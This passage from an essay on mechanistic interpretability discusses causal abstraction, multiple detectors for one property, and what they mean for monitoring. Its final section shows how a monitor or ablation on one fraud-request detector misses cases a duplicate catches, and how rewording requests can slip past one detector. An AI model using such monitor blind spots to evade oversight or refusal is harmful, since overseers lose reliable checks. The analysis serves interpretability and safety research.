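Geiger and colleagues start with a simple account of how a system might perform a task, then look for parts of the network that play each role in it. One of their examples, which children and chimpanzees can learn, is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A simple way to do this uses one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a final step that compares the two variables.

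Suppose the second pair consists of two faces, x and y, each with the value 1 if it is smiling and 0 if it is frowning. In a small network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, two units handle this pair:

first unit = max(0, x − y)

second unit = max(0, y − x)

Both units are 0 when the faces match. If only x is smiling, the first unit is 1, and if only y is smiling, the second is 1. Neither unit alone is enough to tell whether the faces match, because each misses one kind of mismatch. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the two units together represent whether the expressions are the same.

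To justify this, they require the network to respond to interventions as the simple account predicts. Changing the variable for the second pair from "same" to "different" must have the same effect on the answer as setting the two units to the corresponding values. If it does, the network implements the simple account, and the units get their content from the variable whose role they play.

This approach can accommodate duplicates. Suppose the network had a second copy of the two units, and later stages registered a mismatch if either copy did. Setting one copy to "same" would not change the result for a mismatched pair, so a researcher would have to assign all four units to the variable and change them together. The researcher could also write a more detailed account with two variables, one for each copy, that both mean "the faces match", and this account would fit the network too. The method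 assigns one group of parts to each variable, but it doesn't assume a unique vehicle for each property, because several variables can have the same content.

The groups can consist of directions in a layer's activation space instead of whole units. In a network trained on the matching task, no grouping of units worked until researchers rotated this space to describe the activations along new directions. But researchers can allow too many kinds of transformation. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any transformation is allowed, however complicated, then under mild conditions every network that gives the right answers implements every algorithm for the task. One network would then have vehicles for the variables of all those algorithms.

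Geiger and colleagues accept this as a minimal sense of implementation, but they don't think every such implementation explains much. A good one should help predict what the network will do with untested inputs. They cite a 2025 study in which variables found with only linear transformations predicted how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes. This test is a sensible way to choose among implementations, and a duplicate detector can pass it as easily as a single one.

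Researchers disagree about whether a network has one correct description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt Harding's criteria and hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that different ways of dividing up a network may suit different purposes. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, suggests that networks may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats. Even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right, a network's one correct explanation could include two detectors for the same property.

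### Monitoring and removing a detector

Finding one detector for a property doesn't show that monitoring or removing it covers every way the network uses that property. Suppose a model has two detectors for requests to help with fraud, and refuses whenever either fires. Each misses 10% of such requests, independently of the other. Out of 1,000 of these requests, the model refuses about 990. A monitor attached to one detector flags only about 900 and misses about 90 of the refusals. If that detector is ablated, the model still refuses about 900.

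Testing may not reveal the gap if both detectors fire at every request in the test set. The monitor will have a perfect record, and will start to miss cases only when people word their requests in ways that set off one detector and not the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal to show how much each kind of evidence supports. If a probe can predict refusal from a layer, refusal is readable there. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the finding will hold for new attempts to get around refusal.

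A developer who wants to remove a property from a network should look for it again afterwards, with new probes and in other layers, and check whether the behaviour that depended on it has stopped. Ablating suspected duplicates together is a better test than ablating each alone. If the behaviour continues, the network is using another route. If it stops, the developer has removed enough for the cases tested, though a backup that those cases didn't activate could remain.
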